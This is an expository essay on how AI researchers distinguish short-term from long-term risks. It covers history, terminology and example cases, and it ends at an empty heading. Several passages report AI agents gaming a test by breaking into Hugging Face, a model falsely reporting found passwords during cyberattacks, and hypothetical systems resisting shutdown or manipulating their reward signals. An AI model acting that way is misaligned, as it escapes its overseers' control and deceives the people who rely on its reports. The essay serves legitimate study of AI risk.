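# Short-term and long-term risks from increasingly capable AI, and how researchers should discuss them

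## Two kinds of worry about AI, and how they came to be discussed apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that carries out tasks with little or no human guidance. Some people worry about harm that AI systems already do, such as speech software that fails for people with some accents, or automation that puts people out of work. Others worry that future systems far more powerful than today's might escape human control and do damage on a global scale. Researchers commonly call these short-term and long-term risks. The two now have separate literatures and, to some extent, separate communities of researchers, although the underlying technical problems often look alike.

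### How machines learn, and what "more capable" means

Most current AI comes from machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes down each step the computer will take. This works for a payroll but not for recognising speech or a face, because nobody can write down the rules by which people do these things. Engineers therefore write a general procedure that learns from examples.

Suppose developers want to turn recorded speech into text. They collect many recordings with correct transcripts and choose an objective function, which measures how well the system is doing. Here, it could be the share of words the system gets wrong. At first the system guesses. During training, the numbers inside it (its parameters) are adjusted a little at a time in whichever direction lowers that share, until it stops falling much. Most of the progress since 2012 has come from neural networks, which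 are large webs of simple calculations loosely modelled on the brain. Burden (2023) explains in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that these networks can learn very complex functions if they get enough examples.

Because nobody writes the finished system's rules, its makers often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. They may also find that it learned something other than what they wanted. Dario Amodei, who had worked on such systems at Baidu and Google, described the problem in an interview that Ariel Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He said that a speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms does very well until someone speaks to it with an accent or from a noisy street. The problem can also lie in the objective. A robot that scores points only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path, because it earns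 no points for avoiding it.

One AI system is more capable than another if it does a task better or can do more kinds of task. In the mid-2010s nearly every system was narrow, and engineers trained a new one for each job. Language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text, later changed this, because a single model can answer questions, summarise documents and write essays. Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* uses "highly capable AI" to mean technology that outperforms humans in all or almost all domains.

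### Four terms for risk

Short-term risks are harms that AI causes now, or that people expect systems like today's to cause within a few years. Amodei's example was Google's photo software, which labelled people of colour as gorillas.

Long-term risk is harm, usually on a large scale, that people expect from AI much more capable than any that exists when they write. The term does not imply a particular date. For example, a system might prevent its operators from switching it off because it could not finish its task once it was off.

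Two further terms describe the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a large share of the world's population. A cyberattack that took over internet-connected cars in many countries and used them as weapons might qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the best-known illustration, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory.

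### From speculation to a bestseller

Fears of this kind long predate machine learning's recent success. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still cleverer machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it later turned to studying the dangers. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Few scientists outside these circles were persuaded. Burden recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees placed two prominent prophets of runaway technological progress at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the main professional association for AI considered the idea of an intelligence explosion and reported general scepticism, though its members recommended more research.

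Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide public. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and by "intelligence" he meant something like skill at prediction and planning. He argued that a machine can combine any level of intelligence, in this sense, with any goal, so a very clever machine need not have wise or kind goals. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources, stay switched on and resist changes to the goal itself. Together, these claims explain how the paperclip machine becomes dangerous without malice. This is now called misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It ends in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

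The argument was almost wholly theoretical, and it assumed that an advanced AI would try to maximise some fixed quantity. Burden questions this assumption. Humans have general intelligence and do not obviously behave that way. Even so, Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, which came out while neural networks were improving fast.

Two famous men then made the subject front-page news. On 24 October 2014, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Musk about AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he said that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was "probably" AI. The report's headline mentioned the threat but left out both qualifiers. On 2 December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was replying to a question about the software that helped him communicate,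 and AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) reports that he also said the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. Neither man did research in machine learning, so researchers in the field had an easy reason to discount them.

### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the money

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that began work in 2014, wanted to bring machine learning researchers into the discussion. It held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and kept the press out so that people would speak freely. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists attendees including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, economists, lawyers, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk. The conference put all its topics before this same group, in separate sessions: jobs and the economy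 on Saturday afternoon, human-level AI and then "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" on Sunday, and law and ethics on Monday.

An open letter followed on 11 January. Its early signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and thousands more people signed later. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommend research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial". The wording is mild, mentioning "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. That probably helps to explain why such a broad group signed, including Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of neural networks, as well as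 Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk. They could sign without taking a view on how large the long-term risk was, as long as they thought research on the subject was worth doing.

Funding followed four days after the letter. CSER (2015) reported that Musk was giving ten million dollars for research grants, most of it for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The first call for proposals offered about six million. Nearly 300 applicants responded, according to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The programme funded research on both long-term and short-term risks. Its 37 winning projects included one on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, one on AI's economic effects and one on human control of weapons.

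### An agenda in two halves

The letter came with a longer document, which *AI Magazine* had already printed in 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) explicitly divided its suggestions into short-term and long-term research priorities. The short-term priorities begin with economics (which jobs will disappear, and who will be worse off) and then cover law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. They end with four technical problems. The long-term priorities address the same four problems for systems that learn as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks.

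| Problem | Short-term version | Long-term version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving that a self-driving car's software keeps to stated limits | Proving it for a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times |
| Validity: is the specification itself right? | A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | A very capable system manipulates the signal that rewards it |
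| Security: can outsiders manipulate the system? | Protecting AI systems from intruders | Also containing a system that may itself behave like an intruder |
| Control: can people still step in? | Passing the wheel between software and driver | Building systems that do not resist shutdown or correction |

The economic, legal and ethical questions have no such counterpart. Russell and colleagues note in the short-term half that automation may widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender, but the long-term half has no heading for the social effects of much more capable AI. The paper thus places injustice in one half, loss of control in the other, and a set of engineering problems in both. Later disputes followed a similar division, though it would be too much to blame them on the paper's layout.

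In 2015, Russell and colleagues defended research on long-term risks by comparing it to home insurance. They argued that a risk that is not negligible justifies a modest research budget, just as homeowners pay a modest premium even though their house will probably never burn down. In reply to those who were sure that human-level AI would not come, they noted that Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but not that any particular prediction is right. The insurance comparison supports spending a small amount, but does not settle how much or what other work it should displace. Some critics called the whole agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues vigorously rejected.

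### Resistance

Many AI researchers did not want to discuss long-term risks. In the most quoted statement of this view, Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, reported the remark and also watched all four of the symposia on AI that the White House held in 2016. She reported that researcher after researcher insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues. When they discussed their own work, many of the problems they raised were control, transparency and bias, which she thought also mattered for advanced AI. Conn criticized the attitude she described and did not count how many researchers held it. But Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who had attended one of the symposia, told her that he had met the same reaction there and elsewhere.

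Ng's comparison has some force. Nobody lives on Mars, so a planner who tackled overcrowding there would have to guess at nearly everything that matters, and might solve a problem that never arises. Conn answered that overpopulation is a problem on Earth too, and that solving it here would spare people the trouble later. Her answer works if the early and late problems are the same, and the table above gives reasons for both hope and doubt about that. Handing the wheel back to a driver and switching off a machine that resists being switched off are both called control, but researchers still have to find out whether solving one helps with the other.

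Some researchers looked for a position in between. In June 2016 Chris Olah, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained on behalf of a group at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley that most earlier discussion of safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper he was announcing, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), kept to accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Amodei told Conn that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that machine learning researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people were building. He thought this would better equip them if the stranger scenarios came up.

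### Two communities

Two research communities have grown up around these concerns. AI ethics researchers focus on injustice and documented harm, including who suffers when a system is biased, who profits from it and who is held responsible. AI safety researchers focus on the failures and dangers of increasingly capable systems, from accidents with robots to loss of control. The two fields overlap considerably. Amodei counted the gorilla label among the incidents that drew him to safety research, and an ethics researcher would call the same incident a clear case of racial harm. Safety research also covers near-term risks, and much of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concerns household robots. Yet members of the two communities have often treated each other as rivals for attention and money, and researchers have since tried to measure how divided they are.

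The events of 2014 to 2016 left many questions open. What do "short-term" and "long-term" measure, if not simply dates? Can we learn anything about later catastrophes from the failures of present systems? How should anyone weigh a harm that is certainly happening against one that may never happen? Steinhardt, who had been in Puerto Rico as a doctoral student, thought that AI researchers should say publicly what they made of both kinds of risk. Was he right, and what have researchers said since? Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now? Who speaks for which concern in 2026? What must researchers include in a statement about risk so that other people can use it?

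## What "short-term" and "long-term" measure

People who use the terms "short-term" and "long-term" usually mean more than when a risk will arise. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, the researcher Miles Brundage described near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today". Long-term issues, in his definition, either arise only once AI is much more advanced or become much more serious then. He therefore defines near-term issues by time but long-term issues by the level of technology. If a company released a vastly better system next month and it caused a new kind of accident, that accident would count as long-term.

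### Four questions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared Brundage's definition with several others. They concluded that writers were using the same two words to answer four different questions, which they call dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the concern involve today's AI systems, or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it involve immediate effects on society, or effects much further in the future?
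- Certainty: do people understand the problem fairly well, or is much of it speculation?
- Extremity: does the concern cover harm of every size, or mainly very large harm?

They sorted phrases from Brundage, a 2018 article by Seth Baum, a 2019 paper by Edward Parson and colleagues, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). The same author often appears in more than one row.

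| Dimension | What "near-term" means | What "long-term" means |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Baum: AI that exists or soon will | Baum: AI that could transform society radically. Brundage: AI much more advanced than today's |
| Impacts | Brundage: issues society faces today. Parson and colleagues: applications that exist or are about to | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh: "longer-term concerns and opportunities" |
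| Certainty | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh: challenges with "fairly clear players and parameters" | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh: concerns that are "less certain" |
| Extremity | (no definition) | Parson and colleagues: existential risks from extreme advances |

None of these writers said that near-term harms are small, but a reader who sees "existential" on one side of the contrast will easily fill in the empty cell on the other side with "minor".

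"Short-term" and "long-term" describe time when they refer to capabilities or impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat the other two dimensions, certainty and extremity, as motives for choosing one kind of work over another. Researchers who want solid evidence will tend to choose problems that people already have, while those who want to prevent the largest harms may have to accept more speculation. All four dimensions are matters of degree. Capabilities, for example, range from a program that labels photographs to a superintelligence, with many possibilities in between.

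A weakness of the scheme is that its "impacts" dimension covers both when an issue arises and how long its consequences last, although Prunkl and Whittlestone begin by listing these separately. A harm can start tomorrow and last fifty years, so anyone who uses the scheme has to say whether they mean timing or duration.

They also placed research groups on a chart with capabilities along the bottom and impacts up the side. The AI Now Institute, which studied current systems and their immediate effects, went in the bottom left corner. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI went along the top, because it worked on distant effects of AI at every level of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own work at the top left, which covers the longer-term effects of fairly ordinary AI. They thought others had neglected this area. They asked, for example, whether injustices that current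 algorithms perpetuate could make inequality very hard to reverse.

How much that example shows depends on what "lasting" means. Inequality that persists for forty years harms people for most of their lives. Someone who worries about a permanent loss of humanity's prospects is thinking of centuries or more, and may reasonably ask how a benefits algorithm could do damage on that scale. People using these two timescales could agree on every fact about the algorithm and still disagree about whether its effects are long-term.

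One remedy is to use the terms for a single dimension throughout. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Baum's definitions, which classify AI by its stage of development and capability. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are working on it with a clear path to release. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI is loosely whatever falls between. When "near-term" describes only the technology, a writer can ask whether near-term AI contributes to existential risk, as this paper does. That question would sound contradictory if "near-term" also meant "small". The drawbacks are that the categories no longer indicate when to expect harm, and that systems move from one category to another as developers build them.

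### A dispute about the wrong question

Confusing the dimensions can lead to a faulty argument, as it did in 2016 when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *MIT Technology Review*. Etzioni had asked AI researchers only when they expected superintelligence to arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

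Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was worried. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's reasoning would also imply that we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

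In terms of the four dimensions, Etzioni had collected evidence about capabilities and used it to dispute a claim about extremity. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and tractable work on the problem was in 2016. This reading is plausible, though Etzioni did not adopt it. In his published response, he apologised for quoting an anonymous insult to Bostrom, repeated that scientists should assess risk from data, and said that time would tell about the rest.

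Dates still matter to the argument because they affect how much researchers can do now. If superintelligence is a century away, they may know too little about it to do anything useful. Etzioni could have used his survey to support that claim. Ng's remark about Mars also makes more sense this way, since he asked how anyone could "productively" worry about a planet on which nobody had set foot. Prunkl and Whittlestone read this as doubt that the work can succeed. Someone with this doubt can accept that the danger is real and still want to spend the money elsewhere.

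Other disagreements don't depend on forecasts. If you believe society owes most to its worst-off members, you may study AI and social justice regardless of what you expect from superintelligence. The same belief could lead you to work on catastrophes if you think the poor would suffer most from them. So you can't infer much about people's reasons from which risks they study.

### Four cases that resist the labels

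Between the mid-2000s and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a risk model the authority used to decide which applications officials should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who could not account for a small part of their costs often had to repay the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state was still compensating families years later.

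None of this required advanced technology, and software that makes important predictions about people usually doesn't. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, most programs that predict crime, insurance claims or child maltreatment use decades-old statistical methods, usually regressions on a few hand-picked features. A researcher who looked for lasting harm only from advanced AI would miss these programs.

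A different sort of harm comes from chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then claimed. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these people the chatbot helps or harms.

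AI help with a biological weapon is almost the reverse case. Nobody has publicly documented an attack in which AI made the decisive difference. But Anthropic added stricter protections when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The model was on sale, and the worst outcome could kill a large share of the world's population.

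Entry-level job losses are the hardest case to classify as short-term or long-term, because the evidence is recent and its meaning is unsettled. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". A rapid loss of such jobs across the economy is therefore still a forecast, although the data may already show its beginning.

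| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Low: a model that scores applications | Began years ago, and can last for decades | High for the harm, lower for the model's share in it | Ruinous for tens of thousands of families in one country |
| Chatbot linked to a suicide | Current general-purpose language model | Immediate and irreversible | The death is certain, its cause disputed | One life in each case, with an unknown number of cases |
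| AI help with a biological weapon | Current systems, or somewhat better ones | Could begin soon, and might last for generations | Low: no documented attack | Possibly catastrophic |
| Rapid loss of entry-level jobs | Current systems, or somewhat better ones | May have begun, and could affect whole careers | Moderate for the gap, lower for the cause and the forecast | Millions of people, mostly without loss of life |

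No row fits neatly under "short-term" or "long-term". The Dutch scandal comes from simple technology and is well documented, but its effects are long-lasting. The biological weapon is speculative and extreme, like a typical long-term worry, but it doesn't require technology from the distant future.

Several of these placements are open to dispute. A critic could exclude the Dutch model from a discussion of AI because it was ordinary statistics. That would be consistent, but it would also exclude much of the automated injustice that AI ethics researchers study. A stronger objection is that the law and the officials caused most of the harm, because the model only chose whom to check. Accepting this would be a reason to rate the case as less certain, but not as less severe.

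Where the chatbot falls on the capabilities scale depends on the year. In 2015 Steinhardt used "advanced AI" to mean technology that performs much more complex and general tasks than the systems of the time could. A program that can discuss a teenager's schoolwork and his despair for months clearly meets that description, though by the standards of 2026 it is an ordinary consumer product. Researchers could also disagree about how extreme the risk is, because a very small risk to each of several hundred million users could add up to a large number of deaths. To place the case properly, they would need to know how often conversations make a person's condition worse and how often they improve it.

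Certainty is the hardest thing to assess for the biological weapon. It is easy to establish that a model can answer difficult questions about viruses, but less easy to establish whether a person with those answers could do the laboratory work, or whether anyone would want to. A single entry for certainty combines these three separate questions. The job figures also have rival explanations, such as higher interest rates and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic.

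### Steinhardt's five dangers, eleven years on

We can also check a label that refers to the future as time passes. In his 2015 essay on whether AI needs precautions beyond those of ordinary engineering, Steinhardt said he was considering only the long-term impacts of advanced or highly capable systems. He limited himself to catastrophic risks and named five: cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, "mis-optimization" (the pursuit of too narrow a goal, as with the paperclip machine), unemployment and opaque systems.

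Of these risks, cyberattacks using AI have developed furthest. Steinhardt was already concerned about them in August 2015. According to notes Open Philanthropy published of a conversation with him that month, he thought AI might let technically skilled attackers do more, and that the most talented people were going into machine learning instead of computer security. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded, though Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. But nobody has taken over large numbers of cars and other connected devices and gained a decisive military advantage, which was Steinhardt's main fear.

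Steinhardt worried that small autonomous drones would be cheap and hard to detect or stop, and small drones now are. Russia and Ukraine have used them in enormous numbers, mostly with human pilots, though some can steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described a drone that users could program to attack without a data connection to an operator, but the panel did not establish that such a drone had killed anyone on its own. No terrorist group is known to have carried out a mass attack with autonomous drones, and no malfunction has caused a disaster that meets Steinhardt's threshold for size.

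Mis-optimization has so far appeared only in forms well short of a global catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the test would be scored. Their goal was narrow, and the break-in was far from Steinhardt's scenario, in which a highly capable AI acquires a large amount of power and harms humanity.

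Steinhardt was least accurate about unemployment. In 2015 he took it as fact that automation was reducing the number of available jobs, and he feared a sudden spike in unemployment. The US unemployment rate fell from about 5% that year to about 3.5% in late 2019, and its later rise during the pandemic had nothing to do with AI. The gap among young workers that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found may be an early sign of what Steinhardt feared, but it is not a spike in unemployment, let alone one that threatens social stability around the world.

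Steinhardt complained in 2015 that models with hundreds of thousands of parameters were hard to understand. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Steinhardt gave the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of the problems opaque systems can cause, and predicted larger ones. It is hard to tell whether these have occurred, because an opaque system's contribution to a failure is hard to trace, as the Dutch case shows. No government has given executive power to a system that its officials can neither understand nor overrule. The nearest case was a gesture by the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, who in September 2025 appointed a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement but remained responsible for it himself.

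Smaller versions of at least three of the five dangers have arrived, while the full-sized versions of all five have not and may never. This is consistent with what Steinhardt wrote, because he used "long-term" to refer to capable systems and global harm rather than to a date. He wrote that AI would not soon outperform people in essentially every domain, but that many of the five risks would arrive on a shorter time scale. A reader who took "long-term" to mean "decades from now" would have been surprised by the cyberattacks of 2025.

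His contemporaries also used the labels differently. Russell and colleagues listed autonomous weapons and lost jobs among their short-term priorities in the same year that Steinhardt discussed both as long-term. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed excessive violence from military robots as a near-term problem. Baum and Steinhardt may not have disagreed about weapons, since Baum was thinking of what armies might do with robots like those that already existed, and Steinhardt of what could go wrong on a global scale.

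Calling a type of danger "short-term" or "long-term" can mislead, because the same name can cover events of very different severity. "Cyberattack" covers everything from a stolen password to an attack that paralyzes a country. The small version can come early and the large one late, or never. Researchers who have classified cyberattacks under one term may fail to notice when the other version becomes urgent.

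### Objections to the words, and the alternatives

Some people also object that the terms are unfair. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that "short term" is inaccurate because bias, inequality and discrimination will be with us for the foreseeable future. The term can also belittle people who give priority to these problems by suggesting that they are short-sighted. "Long term", by contrast, flatters the people who use it by implying that they can see further than others. Bristow and colleagues think it is probably inaccurate too, because difficulties in controlling AI may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not already.

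The charge of inaccuracy seems right, at least for lasting injustice. A family that lost its savings to a false accusation in 2012 did not have a short-term problem. Defenders of the term can answer that it refers to when a harm begins, or to the technology behind it, not to how much the harm matters. Definitions like Brundage's support them. But a listener hears the term without the definition, and in ordinary English a short-term problem is one that will soon be over.

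"Long-term" can also mislead in the other direction. If very capable AI may be only a few years away, the term can lead people to think they have time when they may not. Although the label at first made one group sound far-sighted, it could now make that group's warnings sound less urgent.

Whether a word belittles somebody is a question about how people argue, not about how likely or severe a harm is. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) similarly distinguishes evaluating particular risks from the politics of risk. Fairer vocabulary could improve the politics without changing any estimate of likelihood or severity.

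The simplest replacements for "short-term" and "long-term" are "present" and "future", which do not suggest that a present harm will soon be over. They still leave out what kind of system is involved. Strictly speaking, every risk also lies in the future, so the risk that a school's software will wrongly accuse a pupil of cheating next week would share a category with the risks from a hypothetical superintelligence. Other writers use more categories. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. These four categories are more precise about timing, but they still sort risks only by when they occur.

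Another proposal is to give more attention to the medium term. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying what current research trends could lead to in 5 to 15 years. It argues that work on present harms tends to react to scandals, such as the racial bias in software that informed parole decisions, and that reacting becomes less feasible as AI enters more important parts of society. Work on human-level AI, in its view, is too abstract to give much guidance on what to do today. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict what a technology will do early on, and by the time they can, it is often too late to change it. In between there may be a "sweet spot", where the effects are predictable enough to prepare for and not yet entrenched.

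This is a sensible research plan, and it would have suited several of Steinhardt's dangers. But the label "medium-term" repeats the old confusion. The Initiative defines it in years, while Baum defines it by capability, as whatever lies between existing AI and human-level AI. If progress is fast, AI could pass through Baum's middle stage before the Initiative's window opens. The term also doesn't indicate how bad a harm would be, and it could cover both a slightly worse job market and a pandemic.

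Sorting risks by severity would fix that. It would separate the biological weapon from disruption to the job market however soon either arrived, and it comes close to what many people mean by "long-term". Steinhardt defended his own high bar on these grounds, arguing that an AI system that harms a few people creates a legal liability but perhaps should not prompt major precautions, whereas damage on a global scale would justify a great deal. But a death like Adam Raine's and the Dutch scandal would both fall below that bar. A scale that counts only total harm also leaves out whether the harm fell mainly on people with little power to resist it, and it mixes documented harms with guesses unless each entry includes its author's level of confidence.

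Risks can also be sorted by subject instead of by time or size. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI safety as treating alignment as a problem of control, and AI ethics as treating it as a problem of justice. Sorting by date misses this difference, since a person can care about justice in any century. But the names "safety" and "ethics" don't separate the two fields well. Bristow and colleagues note that protecting people in the distant future is itself an ethical question, so "ethics" is a poor name for only one of the fields. Discrimination is also a matter of safety for someone whom a biased police system picks out. The Dutch scandal involved both justice and control, because parents had no effective way to contest the decisions against them.

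Subject labels may also harden the division they describe. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) warns that a perceived split between near-term and long-term work could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the same could happen with "ethics" and "safety". In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their lowest rating applies to any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper on bias in credit scores, for example, may have no reason to bring up superintelligence. The result shows that most researchers keep to their own subject, but not whether the labels have anything to do with it.

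Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to say whether "long-term" refers to the technology or to its effects, and to state the assumptions behind their priorities. They do not propose new terms. As an example, they cite Parson and colleagues, who said they had chosen an intermediate scale of impacts and time because their expertise was most useful there and others had neglected it. This approach loses less information than any of the replacement terms. But it takes a sentence or two each time, and there is room for that in a paper but not in a news headline, so "short-term" and "long-term" will probably stay in use.

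## How present failures relate to later catastrophe

People who say that present failures and later catastrophes are connected may mean any of three things. The two may share causes, so that the flaw that makes a speech recogniser fail on an accent would also make a far more capable system dangerous. Many smaller harms may add up until society cannot recover. Or work on one kind of risk may also reduce the other. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, two risks could have the same cause but need different remedies.

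In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly argue that work on present risks and work on long-term risks are connected. They say people who worry about the long term should attend to present issues, because the policies, research directions and collaborations that form now could change what happens later. People who work on present issues could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. The two kinds of work may support each other even if biased software and a runaway superintelligence share no technical cause. For example, a regulator that has learned to inspect credit-scoring software has trained staff and legal powers that it could also use to address larger risks.

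### Bridges and learned models

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt made an early technical case that short-term and long-term risks share causes. He asked whether AI deserves the same engineering care as a bridge, and whether it needs further precautions. He thought even the systems of 2015 deserved that care, but that machine learning did not yet meet the standard. He attributed this to a lack of mature methods for engineering the models that programs produced, rather than to the programmers, many of whom he considered excellent.

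He wrote that these models had four defects. They were opaque, because nobody could easily trace how so many parameters led to a prediction. They were monolithic, meaning that engineers could not split them into parts with separate jobs, so any change might alter behaviour throughout the model. They were fragile, because they could do badly on data unlike their training data. And they were poorly understood, because engineers could seldom tell beforehand whether a model that worked in one situation would work in another. This differs from opacity, because it is possible to predict behaviour without knowing what produces it, as dog owners often do with their dogs.

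Steinhardt's example of fragility came from Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu, who studied a program that picks out names in text. It was 92% accurate on one set of data but 58% accurate on another that looked much the same, and the first score gave no sign of the drop.

Daumé and Marcu published that result in 2006, and it no longer describes what AI can do. Developers now train language models on text of nearly every kind, and a single model can usually find the names in a new collection without special preparation. But the general problem remained, and Steinhardt and three other researchers returned to it six years after his essay. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) listed robustness, the ability to withstand hazards, as one of four problems ready for research. The others were spotting hazards, steering models, and reducing the dangers of deploying them. By then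 models were growing quickly and acquiring new abilities, so researchers had to ask what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation as well as how many mistakes it would make.

A bridge also has the advantage that everyone agrees on what it must do. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* compares bridges with AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). Its author, who once worked at an engineering firm, says the designer of a bridge knows how far it is allowed to sway under a given load and wind. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs an innovative company by itself.

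Steinhardt had made a similar point to support his tentative yes to the second question. He also gave other reasons why highly capable AI might be unusually hard to control. It might have far more possible actions than a bridge or an engine, and it might learn so fast that engineers could not rely on trial and error. These problems are not simply worse versions of the four defects. Repairing all four would help engineers a great deal, because they could see what a paperclip machine was about to do, but they would still have to give it a better goal. So Steinhardt's essay only partly supports the claim of shared causes. He thought the ordinary defects were worth fixing at once, but that some dangers would remain afterwards.

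### Why facts are easier to learn than values

Steinhardt's most interesting reason was that a system's abilities would be easier to improve than its values. An AI with a wrong belief about the weather can find out when it rains, but one with a wrong goal may predict everything correctly, succeed in all its plans and never come across evidence that the goal is wrong. He considered this asymmetry between facts and values fundamental and expected it to outlast the technology of the time.

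Human examples don't fully solve the problem. People are often mistaken about what they value, so the labels they supply will contain systematic errors. They also behave badly, so a system that learned values by watching them would pick up some of their vices.

In 2015 programmers wrote almost every system's goal by hand. Today developers shape language models largely through feedback. People or other models judge the answers, and training makes the kind they favour more likely. The models also learn much about human values from text. This weakens Steinhardt's argument, because what people value is a fact and language models can describe it well. But a system can describe a value without acting on it. Feedback also teaches a model which answers the judges liked, and judges can like a bad answer. If an automatic score replaces the judges, training will favour whatever raises the score, including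 cheating that the scoring doesn't detect.

### The Hugging Face incident

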